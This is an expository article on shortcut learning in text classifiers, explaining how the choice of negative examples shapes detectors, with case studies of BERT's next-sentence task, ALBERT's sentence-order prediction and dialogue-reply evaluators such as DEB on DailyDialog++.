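# Shortcut learning in text classifiers and the choice of negative examples

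## What a shortcut is and how the choice of negatives creates one

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a trained model to rely on a feature that accompanies the right answer in its training data but may not do so elsewhere. Such a model does well on test examples collected in the same way as the training examples, but badly on examples from other sources. Researchers have found the problem in medical imaging, object recognition, robotics and language processing. In text classification, it often arises from the choice of negative examples. To teach a model to recognise one kind of text, developers must also show it texts of other kinds, and the source of those other texts largely determines what the model learns.

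A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to a category. Its developers collect example texts, label each with the correct answer, and run an optimisation procedure that adjusts the program's numerical parameters until its outputs match the labels, rather than writing the rules themselves. A detector is a classifier that decides whether a text belongs to one class of interest. That class, the positive class, might be scams, abusive comments or fitting replies to a question. Examples labelled as not belonging to it form the negative class. Most detectors output a score between 0 and 1, which can be read as a probability, and a threshold (often 0.5) turns the score into a yes-or-no answer. Some detectors are large neural networks that take the text itself as input. Others are probes, which are small, usually linear classifiers trained on the internal activations of a language model.

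A developer building a scam classifier can collect scams directly, but the negative class, "not a scam", covers all other text. Nobody can draw a representative sample of that, so developers use whatever examples they can get. Negative-class construction is the way they assemble these examples, and many papers describe it in a line or two.

The false-positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the detector flags. A false negative is a positive that it misses. The AUC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive above a randomly chosen negative, so it doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

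A cue is any feature of the input that correlates with the label in the training data, such as a word, a date format, the length of the text or a style of writing. Most cues are harmless, and many are what the developers hoped the model would find. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account of the harmful ones. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that score well on the usual benchmarks but fail under harder tests, such as the conditions of real use. The paper sorts decision rules by how widely they generalize. Some fit only the training examples, which is ordinary overfitting and shows up in a test on new examples from the same source. Both the intended rule and shortcuts pass that test, and telling them apart requires data collected differently. People now commonly call the cue itself a shortcut when a trained model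 relies on it and it stops predicting the label on data from other sources.

In their toy example, a small network learned to sort pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but could only guess when the experimenters moved the shapes, because it had learned to sort by position. At least three rules fitted the training pictures (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and nothing in those pictures indicated that the experimenters meant shape. The same article gives a more serious example, a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token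 on the scan, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there.

### What the sampled negatives do to the target

Most detectors learn by minimising log loss, also called cross-entropy, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The penalty is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. If a text appears many times in training, 70% of the time with the positive label, the output with the lowest average penalty for that text is 0.7. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, log loss pushes each output towards the share of positives among training examples of that kind.

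Bayes' rule puts this share in a more useful form. Write p(x | positive) for the probability of text x among the positives, and q(x) for its probability among the negatives that the developers sampled. The logarithm of the odds that the detector gives to "positive" approaches

log [ p(x | positive) / q(x) ] + log [ number of positives / number of negatives ]

*Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvarinen, 2023) gives the same equation with different letters. The equation's second term is the same for every text, so an imbalance between the classes only moves all the scores up or down together. Differences between the scores come from the ratio, whose denominator is determined by the negatives. A feature that is equally common in both classes cancels out, and any other feature has a weight that depends only on how much more common it is in one class than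 in the other. Changing the negatives therefore changes what the detector should learn, even if the positives, the network and the documented definition of a scam stay the same.

Chehab and his co-authors work on noise-contrastive estimation, in which researchers learn the distribution of the data by training a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise. They list the choice of noise as one of four design decisions, along with the proportion of noise to data, the loss and the total number of examples. The researcher has specified the noise distribution q and can subtract its effect afterwards. The builder of a scam detector cannot do this, because nobody can write down the probability of a chat on someone else's website.

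Real training only approximates the formula, and the approximation is worst in the case that matters here, when the two distributions differ substantially. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *"Noisier" Noise Contrastive Estimation is (Almost) Maximum Likelihood* that the ratio is then hard to estimate accurately. The formula still shows what would go wrong even if training worked perfectly.

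Suppose a scam-chat detector is trained on equal numbers of positives, which are scam chats from one website, and negatives, which are ordinary chats from another. A request for money occurs in 80% of the scam chats and 10% of the ordinary ones. A timestamp format occurs in 99% of the scam chats and 1% of the ordinary ones, only because the two sites print the time differently. Suppose also that the two cues are independent within each class, so their likelihood ratios multiply.

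A scam chat arrives that asks for money but lacks the timestamp. The request multiplies the odds of a scam by 0.80/0.10, or 8, and the missing timestamp multiplies them by 0.01/0.99, or about 1/99. The resulting odds are 0.081, a probability of 0.07, so the classifier lets the scam through. If the developers had instead used ordinary chats from the scam site as negatives, and people there also asked for money in 10% of ordinary chats, the timestamp would occur in 99% of both classes. Its ratio would be 1 whether it was present or absent, so the same chat would get odds of 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89.

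| Chat | Score with negatives from the other site | Score with negatives from the scam site |
|---|---|---|
| Request for money, timestamp | 0.999 | 0.89 |
| No request, timestamp | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| Request for money, no timestamp | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| No request, no timestamp | 0.002 | 0.18 |

When the negatives come from the other site, the timestamp alone determines how the detector classifies a chat at a threshold of 0.5, whether or not the chat contains a request for money. This detector is right 99% of the time on a test set from the same two sites. The detector trained with negatives from the scam site is right only 85% of the time on its own test set, because a request for money is an imperfect sign of a scam. A developer who compared these two figures would wrongly choose the first detector, which would flag 99% of the innocent chats on the scam site.

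On the scam site, this ideal detector still ranks chats almost as well as a detector that uses only the request, with an AUC of 0.84 against 0.85, because its formula adds the cues together and discards neither. A developer who noticed the problem could fix much of it by moving the threshold, though this often works less well for trained networks.

The scam-site chats in the second version are matched negatives: they share a source, a period or a topic with the positives, so the shared feature cannot separate the classes. When the detector judges pairs, such as a question and a reply, the easiest negative to build is a random negative, which pairs a text with a reply or sentence from elsewhere in the corpus. A hard negative is chosen or written to resemble the positives in topic, wording or form. Hard negatives remove easy cues, but the more closely a sampled text resembles the positives,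 the more likely it is to be one. For example, an "ordinary" chat may turn out to be a scam that no user reported. Such a mislabelled negative teaches the detector to let scams pass.

Chehab and colleagues prove that for noise-contrastive estimation, the best noise generally has a different distribution from the data. This contradicts the common assumption in machine learning that the most instructive negatives have the same distribution as the positives. They add that the gain may be modest and the ideal noise hard to sample. They measure the error in estimating a distribution, so the result does not carry over directly to detectors, but it is a reason to doubt that harder negatives, meaning those closer to the positives, are always better.

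### Why the easier cue wins

An ideal detector would weigh the timestamp and the request for money by their ratios. Experiments with cues of known quality have found that trained networks instead give too much weight to cues that are easy to pick up.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built artificial data in which every example was a list of 50 numbers. One simple number separated the classes at a single threshold, with positive examples on one side and negatives on the other. Each of the remaining numbers also determined the label, but its positive and negative regions alternated in five bands, so a model needed several thresholds to use it. After training, the experimenters shuffled some of the numbers among the examples, which destroyed their connection with the label, and measured the networks' performance. Shuffling the simple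 number reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the banded ones had no effect, even in a version with 249 banded numbers and one simple one. When the simple number was missing, the networks learned the banded ones with full accuracy.

They repeated the test with pictures that had a handwritten digit (zero or one) on top and a photograph (car or truck) below. Four well-known image networks used the digit and ignored the photograph, although a network trained on the photographs alone got 95.4% of them right. In the most telling variant, the simple cue supported an accuracy of only 95%, while seven-band numbers still gave the answer every time. The networks still used the simple cue and scored about 95%. These are extreme results on artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers have had to work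 with semi-synthetic datasets, in which the features are easy to name, because there is no general and rigorous definition of a "feature".

Simplicity in this sense means the number of cuts that a cue requires. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses a broader idea, availability, which is how easily a model can extract a feature from the input. It separates this from predictivity, which is how reliably the feature indicates the label. The study used artificial examples with two features. The core feature gave the right label 90% of the time. The potential shortcut was never more predictive than the core feature and was usually less so, but the experimenters could make it more available by scaling it up within the input, by a factor of up to 64. They then compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data.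 When two features are correlated, the optimal classifier may also rely on the less predictive one, so only reliance beyond that counts as bias.

When two features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive, and deeper networks did so more strongly. A mathematical analysis of wide two-layer networks, under several simplifying approximations, shows that the preference depends on the product of a feature's scale and the distance it puts between the classes, so a large enough scale can make up for poor separation. The effect also appeared when a network had to identify the kind of bird in photographs with land or water backgrounds. The network relied on the background more than the statistics of the data warranted, and when the experimenters shrank the background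 or removed its colour, accuracy improved on birds whose background did not match their kind.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can rely on a shortcut even when a perfectly reliable cue is available, and does so in a very simple setting. Each of the 1,000 training examples consisted of 300 numbers. The first was the label itself. The second agreed with the label 90% of the time but was ten times as large, and the other 298 were noise. In the test data, the second number agreed with the label only 10% of the time. A linear model that used only the first number would have been right every time. Ordinary training produced a model that got every training example right but fewer than 40% of the test examples.

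This happens because log loss keeps falling as scores grow more confident, even after the model classifies every training example correctly. Training therefore continues to increase the margins, the amounts by which the scores fall on the correct side. Earlier mathematical work had shown that when a linear model can separate the classes, this leads to the solution that gives every training example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights. The shortcut feature has large values, so it needs only a small weight to produce a given margin. It gets a tenth of the training examples wrong, and the model fits those through the noise, in effect by memorising them. Accuracy was around 90% on test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and around 30% on the others.

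If this is right, a loss that stops rewarding extra margin should help, and it does. Puli and colleagues tested four such losses on datasets including CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which toxicity correlates with mentions of certain demographic groups. On the combination of label and group with the lowest accuracy, ordinary training reached 60.1%. The four altered losses reached between 67.8% and 69.9%, which still leaves more than 30% of those comments misclassified.

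These accounts do not fully agree. Puli and colleagues object that a bias towards simple functions describes only the early stage of training and does not explain why the better feature fails to catch up later. They add that it cannot explain a preference between two features that are both linear. Hermann and colleagues found linear models nearly free of bias, whereas the model that failed so badly in the 300-number experiment was linear. The most likely reason for this difference is noise. The inputs in Hermann's artificial experiments contained only the two features, so a model had no irrelevant detail it could use to memorise the exceptions. Text is full of such detail, such as names, typing errors and rare words. A linear text detector is therefore probably no more trustworthy in this respect than a nonlinear one.

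A timestamp is one fixed pattern, while people can ask for money in hundreds of ways, so the timestamp is plausibly the more available cue. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested planted cues in real text. In one experiment, the researchers inserted the word "honestly" into short online comments at a rate that depended on the emotion expressed: never for neutral comments, a third of the time for amusement, two thirds for joy, and always for excitement. They then trained BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, to name the emotion. Its accuracy was 91% on test comments with the same pattern and 20% on comments with the pattern reversed. Writing style also served as a cue. When the researchers had a language model rewrite the comments in a formal or casual style tied to emotion, reversing the pattern lowered accuracy from 89% to 30%. They also tested three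 Llama models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and found that larger models were not necessarily more robust.

### A cue in the data, a cue in use, and harm

Three claims about shortcuts need separate evidence: that a cue exists in the data, that a trained model uses it, and that its use does harm after deployment. Discussions of shortcuts often conflate them. Counting words in a dataset shows only that a cue exists. For example, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) examines MNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" occurs as when it does not. This does not show whether a model trained on MNLI uses the word "never".

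To find cues that nobody has thought to count, researchers usually use a partial-input baseline. They train a model on a part of the input that should not suffice to predict the label, such as the reply without the conversation, or the timestamps without the messages. If the model beats chance by a wide margin, that part contains information about the label. Geirhos and colleagues recommend such baselines and mention models that answered questions about a film without access to it. The result describes only the dataset, and a model trained on the full input may rely on other features. A strong partial-input score can also reflect legitimate evidence, since some replies are suspicious in any conversation.

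A challenge set tests whether a model relies on a suspected cue by using examples in which the cue and the correct label disagree, such as scam chats without the timestamp and ordinary chats with it. The reversed comments of Zhou and colleagues are a challenge set, as are the pictures from vision research that give a cat the skin of an elephant to test whether a network goes by texture or shape. A model that fails on such examples but succeeds on ordinary ones has probably relied on the cue, but the failure could have another cause, because examples that break a pattern may be unusual in other ways.

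An intervention on the input comes closer to proof. The experimenter changes only the cue in a text and compares the scores before and after. Shah and colleagues did this by shuffling numbers, which are easier to change in isolation than parts of a sentence. Ravuru and Srivastava had one language model rewrite each text with the smallest change that removed the pattern, ran a program to confirm that the pattern was gone, and had another language model check that the meaning relevant to the label had survived. They counted a pattern as used only if removing it lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label by a statistically significant amount. Of ten patterns that correlated with labels in MNLI, BERT used nine, and RoBERTa, a later model of the same family, used six. On sentiment data, where the task was to tell favourable from unfavourable texts, the procedure found no pattern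 in use. The same correlations in the same data can thus matter to one model and not to another, which counting the correlations would not reveal. The method's weakness is that a rewrite may also make the sentence clumsier or shift its emphasis, and the score may move for that reason.

Whether a shortcut does harm depends on where the detector is used next. The closest way to check this in advance is a held-out-source test, which uses data from a source that supplied no training examples, such as a third website or a new hospital. The pneumonia model failed this kind of test. Testing on a random portion of the original data is no substitute, because that portion contains the same cues in the same proportions as the training data. But performance can drop on a new source for many reasons. The scammers there may use different tricks, or the chats may be shorter, and it takes a challenge set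 or an intervention to show that a particular cue caused the drop. A detector can also pass the test while still relying on its shortcut. This will happen if the third website runs on the same software as the scam site and prints the same timestamps, and the test takes its positives from that website's scams and again takes its negatives from elsewhere.

### Incidental to what

The timestamp is incidental to fraud and the request for money is essential to it, but whether a cue misleads also depends on where the detector will be used. An investigator sorting a mixed archive from the same two websites, in the same proportions, could hardly do better than the timestamp, though it would not help a moderator on the scam site.

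The request for money can also become a shortcut. If we move the better detector, whose negatives came from the scam site, to an online marketplace where 80% of honest chats mention a payment, the request occurs equally often in both classes and no longer helps tell them apart. The detector still multiplies the odds by 8 whenever a chat contains one, so it flags 80% of the honest customers.

Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Puli and colleagues define a stable feature as one that keeps its relationship with the label across settings, so their definition also depends on someone first choosing the settings. (A stricter view, which other researchers dispute, treats any correlation between a single word and a label as spurious wherever the model will be used.) In terms of the formula, the detector's scores suit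 a setting to the extent that q, the distribution of the sampled negatives, resembles the ordinary texts in that setting. Developers can judge that resemblance only if they decide where the detector will be used before they collect the negatives, and readers can't judge it from a paper that reports only one accuracy figure on a random split.

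## BERT's next-sentence task and its randomly chosen sentences

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google trained the model on two tasks before it was adapted to particular uses. In one, it had to fill in hidden words. In the other, next-sentence prediction, it received two segments of text, A and B, and had to predict whether B followed A in the original document. The examples came from English Wikipedia and a collection of books. Half the time B was the real continuation, and half the time it was a random segment from elsewhere in the corpus. The segments were usually longer than a sentence, and a pair could run to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the paper's illustration, the first sentence is about a man going to a store, and the second is about either him buying milk or penguins being flightless birds.

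The next-sentence task was meant to teach BERT how sentences relate to each other, which matters for answering questions and for judging whether one statement follows from another. The examples were also easy to produce from any collection of documents. The finished model classified 97% to 98% of the pairs correctly. That could mean that it had learned how sentences connect, or that the randomly chosen sentences were easy to spot because they were off topic.

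### What random pairing teaches

Write p(a, b) for the probability that segments a and b stand next to each other in that order, and p(a) and p(b) for how common each is on its own. The positives come from p(a, b). Each negative combines two independent draws, so its probability is p(a)p(b). The two classes are equally large, so the ideal classifier's log-odds, which depend on the ratio of the two distributions, are

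log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ] = log [ p(b | a) / p(b) ]

where p(b | a) is the probability that b comes next after a. The score measures how much more likely b is after a than at a random place in the corpus. Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2020), in *Contrastive estimation reveals topic posterior information to linear models*, derive the same ratio for a classifier that decides whether two half-documents belong together, and they mention BERT's task as a related case.

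Suppose that every segment has one recognisable topic, and write t for the topic of b. The score then splits into two parts:

log [ p(t | a) / p(t) ] + log [ p(b | a, t) / p(b | t) ]

The first term measures how strongly a indicates b's topic. The second measures how much better b fits after a than other segments on the same topic do, and it includes the effects of order, logic and pronoun reference.

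A classifier can do the next-sentence task almost perfectly by matching topics alone. In a corpus with 100 equally common topics, where a continuation always stays on topic, a random segment shares the first segment's topic one time in 100. A classifier that answers "next" whenever the topics match gets all the positives and 99% of the negatives right, which is 99.5% of a balanced set. An untrained classifier that gives every pair a probability of 0.5 has an average log loss of 0.693, while one that makes the best possible use of topic alone has an average loss of 0.028. Learning about order and logic could then reduce the loss by at most 0.028, or 4% of the original loss, so training pushes the network only weakly towards learning them.

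Real topics overlap and drift, and BERT did not reach 99.5%. But neighbouring segments share much more than a subject. Two passages from the same novel contain the same characters' names, and two from the same Wikipedia article may share a rare technical term. "Topic" in the formula can stand for all of these shared features.

A partial-input baseline would not have revealed the problem. Segment B has the same distribution, p(b), in the positive and negative examples, so a model given only B could do no better than chance. The easy cue depends on the relation between the two segments, which is also what the developers wanted the network to use.

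Tosh and colleagues prove a sharper result for simplified text, in which the words of a document are independent once we know its topic. The second term is then zero, and the ideal score depends on the first segment only through the probabilities of its possible topics. They count this as a success because they want to sort documents by subject with few labelled examples, and random pairing extracts the subject from unlabelled text. Their simplified text has no word order, so the proof doesn't show how much order a network learns from real documents.

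### Swapping the two segments

In *ALBERT*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested the suspicion about topic by changing only the negatives. ALBERT is a variant of BERT with far fewer parameters. In its task, called sentence-order prediction, the positives were again two consecutive segments, but the negatives were the same two segments in reverse order. The ideal log-odds for this task are log [ p(a, b) / p(b, a) ]. Anything that two neighbours share regardless of order, such as their subject, names or vocabulary, contributes equally to the numerator and the denominator and cancels. These are an extreme form of matched negatives, because both classes contain exactly the same texts.

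The researchers trained three versions of a 12-million-parameter ALBERT on the same text: one only to predict hidden words, one with next-sentence prediction added, and one with sentence-order prediction added. They tested each version on both sentence tasks and then adapted it to five benchmarks. In SQuAD 1.1, a model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph, and SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that the paragraph does not answer. MNLI is the inference dataset of sentence pairs. In SST-2, a model judges whether a sentence from a film review is favourable, and RACE has reading-comprehension questions from English exams in China.

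| Added task | Next-sentence accuracy | Sentence-order accuracy | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | RACE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 53.3 | 88.6 | 78.1 | 81.5 | 89.9 | 61.7 | 79.0 |
| Next sentence (random negatives) | 90.5 | 52.0 | 88.4 | 77.2 | 81.6 | 91.1 | 62.3 | 79.2 |
| Sentence order (swapped negatives) | 78.9 | 86.5 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 82.0 | 90.3 | 64.0 | 80.1 |

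The SQuAD columns give F1, a score that rewards partial overlap with the correct answer, and the other benchmark columns give accuracy. (The average also takes in the share of exact matches on SQuAD.)

The model trained on random negatives scored 90.5% on its own task and 52.0% on sentence order, slightly below the model trained with no sentence task. The sentence-order test is a challenge set for this model because the two sentences in every pair share a topic, which the model associates with "next", but half the pairs are in reverse order. Random pairing almost never produces two neighbouring sentences in reverse, so training did not penalise the model for accepting them.

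Transfer in the other direction worked much better. The model trained on swapped segments got 78.9% on next-sentence prediction, although its training included no unrelated pairs. Lan and colleagues suggest that it used breaks in coherence. To tell which of two segments comes first, a network can use a pronoun in one that refers to a person in the other, or an event that follows from an earlier one. Random pairs have few such links. A classifier that judged only order would have no reason to reject random pairs more often than it accepted them, but this model must have rejected at least 58% of them to reach 78.9%, even if it accepted every true continuation.

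Lan and colleagues conclude that next-sentence prediction "ends up modeling only topic shift". The word "only" is a little stronger than the evidence supports. A network could give the correct order a slightly higher score every time and still get 50% accuracy if both scores were above the threshold. The experiment shows that topic determined the network's decisions, but the network may still have encoded some information about order.

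Swapped negatives improved benchmark results slightly, raising the average by 1.1 points over no sentence task, compared with 0.2 for random negatives. The largest difference between the two was 2.8 points, on SQuAD 2.0. Random negatives did better on SST-2, which uses single sentences. According to the paper, random negatives are also weak because predicting hidden words already teaches a network about topic. For example, knowing that an article is about birds helps a network guess a missing word in it. The next-sentence task therefore mostly taught the network what it was already learning from predicting hidden words.

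### Was the task worth keeping?

When Devlin and colleagues trained BERT without the next-sentence task, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 84.9% on QNLI, where a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Performance on MNLI and SQuAD 1.1 fell by about half a point.

Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, reached the opposite conclusion. They compared BERT's original format with continuous text from a single document and no next-sentence task, taking medians over five random starting points. Continuous text did better on SQuAD 2.0 (79.7 against 78.7), MNLI (84.7 against 84.0) and RACE (65.6 against 64.2), and slightly worse on SST-2. They suspect that the earlier test may have removed the task but kept the paired segments. Half of the inputs would then still have joined two unrelated texts, even though no task used the pairing. If so, the random segments also made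 it harder for the network to learn to fill in words, because they shortened the stretches of connected text it learned from.

This comparison changed the task and the input format together, so it cannot separate their effects. It also left out QNLI, where the earlier test had shown the greatest benefit. The final RoBERTa set a record on QNLI without next-sentence prediction, but it had ten times as much training text. *ALBERT* is the cleaner experiment on the choice of negatives, and it is supported by a broader comparison in *On Losses for Modern Language Models* (2020), which tried 14 additional training tasks. That paper describes next-sentence prediction as often solvable by overlap in vocabulary. Sentence ordering and a task on whether sentences are adjacent beat next-sentence prediction on every inference benchmark.

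Next-sentence training has proved useful for classifying text by topic. *NSP-BERT* (2021) classifies text using BERT's next-sentence output, without further training. It pairs a text with a prompt for each possible category and chooses the pair with the best score. As expected from the formula, it did especially well on datasets with many topics, such as news and questions from Yahoo!.

There is also some evidence that BERT encodes more about sentence order than the 52.0% indicates. DiscoEval, a set of seven tests of how sentences fit together, uses probes on a network whose parameters stay fixed. In one test, the probe has to tell whether two sentences are in the right order. *Pretraining with Contrastive Sentence Objectives Improves Discourse Performance of Language Models* (Iter, Guu and colleagues, 2020) reports scores on this test of 68.5% for BERT and 58.7% for RoBERTa. The next-sentence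 task may account for the difference, but the two models also differ in training data and input format, and the BERT figure comes from an earlier paper with a somewhat different procedure.

### Mixing random and nearby segments

*StructBERT* (2019) combined random and swapped negatives in a single task with three answers: B comes next, B comes before, or B is from another document. Removing that task lowered the model's results on sentence-pair benchmarks.

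Iter and colleagues went further with CONPONO, in which the network receives a four-sentence passage and has to pick out the segment that lies a given distance before or after it. Of the 32 candidates, one is correct, three are hard negatives from other positions in the same document, and 28 are random segments from other documents. Topic rules out the random segments, except when one happens to share the passage's topic, but leaves a one-in-four guess among the rest. A network that used topic perfectly and nothing else would still have 40% of its original loss (log 4 out of log 32), compared with 4% in the example with 100 topics. The random negatives are as easy to reject as before, but rejecting them no longer accounts for nearly all of what the network can learn from the task.

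On DiscoEval, CONPONO averaged 63.0%, against 57.7% for the original BERT and 60.6% for a BERT with extra training on swapped segments. The comparison with the swapped-segment model is the fair one because both models started from BERT's parameters and received the same amount of extra training. On two benchmarks of everyday reasoning, CONPONO scored higher than the swapped-segment model at choosing a plausible cause or effect (69.0% against 67.0%) but lower at judging whether one sentence follows from another (70.0% against 71.1%).

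The model improved because it had to distinguish a segment next to the passage from one slightly further away. The random negatives do not seem to explain the improvement. When the researchers limited the targets to immediate neighbours and kept the random segments, accuracy on the ordering test fell from 76.8% to 66.0%, below the 72.0% achieved with swapped segments alone.

Ordering tasks have easy cues of their own. A sentence that begins with "but" or "then" probably comes second, whatever its topic. Iter and colleagues examined the ordering examples that only CONPONO or only BERT got right. Such connecting words were 15% more frequent than in the training data where only CONPONO was right, and 11% more frequent where only BERT was right, while random samples of the same size varied by about 1%. They infer that both models relied heavily on these words. Removing the words and measuring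 the change in scores would have given stronger evidence. Swapping the segments eliminated topic as a cue but did not guarantee that the network would learn to follow an argument.

### What later models do

These experiments date from 2018 to 2020, and the debate over this task has mostly ended. Some developers immediately switched to predicting sentence order, as *BERTje* (2019) did for a Dutch model. Others dropped the sentence task altogether. *Patent Language Model Pretraining with ModernBERT* (2025), which applies a newer design to patents, trains its model only to predict hidden words, citing the minimal benefit of next-sentence prediction.

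Sentence pairs now tend to enter training at a later stage. *NeoBERT* (2025) describes the usual sequence for encoders, the family of models that includes BERT. They first learn by predicting hidden words, and developers who want to use them for search or clustering then train them to tell positive sentence pairs from negative ones. Developers must again choose negatives at this second stage. A similar choice arises for single words in replaced-token detection, the method behind *ModernELECTRA* (2026), in which a small generator replaces some words and the encoder has to identify which words are original. The paper mentions a refinement from 2021 that favours replacements the encoder is likely to get wrong.

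New training tasks can introduce new shortcuts. *OntoBook* (2026) trains a medical encoder to predict how two concepts are related, using text that a program generates from a database of medical terms. The raw text contains fixed markers that reveal the relation, such as a French phrase meaning "to be distinguished from". *OntoBook* uses a version rewritten as textbook prose and suggests that this forced the network to learn from the content. Rewriting made little difference to a model trained only to predict hidden words (an average F1 of 48.7 against 48.1), while the full method, which combines rewriting with relation prediction, scored about 4 points higher. This pattern fits a formatting shortcut, but a direct test would train the network to predict relations on the raw text and then remove the markers.

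## Models that judge replies, trained on replies from other conversations

Dialogue researchers train models on a task similar to BERT's next-sentence prediction. The model is given a conversation so far, called the context, and a candidate reply, and decides whether the reply fits. Such models have two main uses. In response selection, the model picks the best reply from a chat system's store of past replies, so a customer-service bot can answer without composing text. In automatic dialogue evaluation, the model scores another chat system's replies, so that system's developers don't have to pay people to read them.

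Simpler evaluation programs compare a reply with the one a person actually gave by counting the words they share. This works poorly because most remarks have many good answers. Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, give the example of someone who likes dancing and swimming and asks about the other person's hobbies. "I paint in my free time" and "I do not have time for hobbies right now" are both good answers, but they share few words. A trained model can accept both because it compares the reply with the context.

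Training a model to judge replies requires both good and wrong replies. Recorded conversations rarely include wrong ones, since a typical corpus has only the reply somebody gave in each context. Paying people to write wrong replies is expensive, so developers usually take replies from other conversations and label them as wrong.

### What a random reply teaches

As with BERT's sentence pairs, the ideal score depends on the ratio of a reply's probability after this context to its probability in general, so a shared topic is often enough to identify the true reply. But people use some replies in many different conversations. "Thank you" is about as likely after one context as after another, so its ratio is close to 1 and gives little evidence that the reply is right or wrong.

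Nugmanova, Smirnov and colleagues (2018), in *Strategy of the Negative Sampling for Training Retrieval-Based Dialogue Systems*, considered this a defect. In their 25,000 support chats from a Russian web portal, greetings and requests to wait took the place of informative replies among the random negatives. One of their solutions was to draw negatives evenly from all the different replies, regardless of how common each was. According to the formula, the ideal score then depends only on how likely the reply is after the context, which favours common replies. This sampling also creates a cue in the reply itself, because greetings become much more common among the positives than among the negatives.

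The models had to pick the true reply from ten candidates, and each did better than the other when the researchers drew the wrong candidates the same way as its training negatives. The model trained on ordinary random negatives succeeded 57% of the time when the wrong candidates followed the original frequencies, and 61% when they were drawn evenly. The model trained on evenly drawn negatives scored 45% and 69%, respectively.

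Human raters then examined each model's top three replies to 400 questions. With evenly drawn negatives, the share of questions with at least one passable reply rose from 40% to 45%, while the share with at least one correct reply fell from 24% to 23%. A model that had learned to favour common replies might well produce this result, but Nugmanova and colleagues did not test that explanation. Two other systems in the study, which looked for a similar past context and reused its reply, gained three or four points in correct replies.

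### DailyDialog++

Sai and colleagues built DailyDialog++ to find out how much random negatives conceal. It extends DailyDialog, a dataset of 13,000 everyday two-person conversations in English. They cut these into 19,071 contexts and had annotators write five good replies for each. For 11,429 of the contexts, annotators also wrote five wrong replies that use words from the context or closely related words. Two other annotators checked every wrong reply and changed or removed any that could pass as an answer. The paper calls these hard negatives "adversarial".

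In one context, a speaker claims to do 30 push-ups a minute and calls it a piece of cake, but the other speaker doesn't believe it. One good reply is "Start your timer, here we go." The adversarial replies include "Would you like to eat a piece of cake before gym?" and a suggestion to push up the window and look out for a minute.

The researchers compared several evaluation models, including RUBER-Large and DEB. RUBER-Large judges how closely a reply is related to its context using recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word. DEB (Dialog Evaluation using BERT) is a BERT model with further training. The data for this training were 727 million pairs of contexts and replies from Reddit, minus a portion kept for testing, and an equal number of random negatives. RUBER-Large had similar training on only 20 million contexts, because the full set would have taken more than 200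 days. The researchers then trained both models on DailyDialog++ with three different choices of negatives. The tests contained equal numbers of good and wrong replies, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Negatives from DailyDialog++ in training | Accuracy with random wrong replies | Accuracy with adversarial wrong replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEB | Random | 88.3% | 66.8% |
| DEB | Adversarial | 86.2% | 82.0% |
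| DEB | Both | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| RUBER-Large | Random | 82.4% | 68.9% |
| RUBER-Large | Adversarial | 64.0% | 90.5% |
| RUBER-Large | Both | 79.9% | 86.5% |

After training on random negatives, DEB accepted 54% of the adversarial replies but only about 11% of the random ones. The 11% figure follows from its accuracy and the 87.9% of good replies that it accepted.

More training of the same kind barely helped with adversarial replies. The original BERT, presumably using its next-sentence output, scored 72.7% with random wrong replies and 58.1% with adversarial ones. The Reddit training raised the first score by 11.5 points and the second by 1.7. But adding adversarial replies for about 100 contexts to the random negatives raised the share of adversarial replies that DEB rejected from 45.6% to 70.9%. Perhaps DEB could already recognise a reply that misses the point, but didn't need to do so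 to reject random negatives. Or perhaps 500 examples were enough for it to learn a peculiarity of how annotators write wrong replies.

Sai and colleagues also altered the good replies and counted how many the models still accepted, which gives some evidence of whether the models relied on topic. DEB accepted 60.1% of the replies when everything but the nouns was removed, and 60.0% when the words were in reverse order. RUBER-Large accepted 70.3% of the reversed replies, not far below the 81.7% it accepted intact, but only 27.9% of those reduced to nouns. Word order therefore mattered little to RUBER-Large, but it needed more than a few topical nouns. Neither model had trained on garbled text, so these figures are only a rough guide to how they treat real sentences.

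The researchers also tested DEB on three other collections, again taking the wrong replies at random from each. It scored 82.7% on Twitter conversations, 78.6% on PersonaChat, where the speakers have assigned personalities, and 62.7% on Holl-E, where every conversation is about films. The lower score on Holl-E is consistent with DEB relying on topic, since even the random replies are about films. But Holl-E's replies also adapt passages from background documents, which makes them unlike ordinary conversation and may also explain the lower score.

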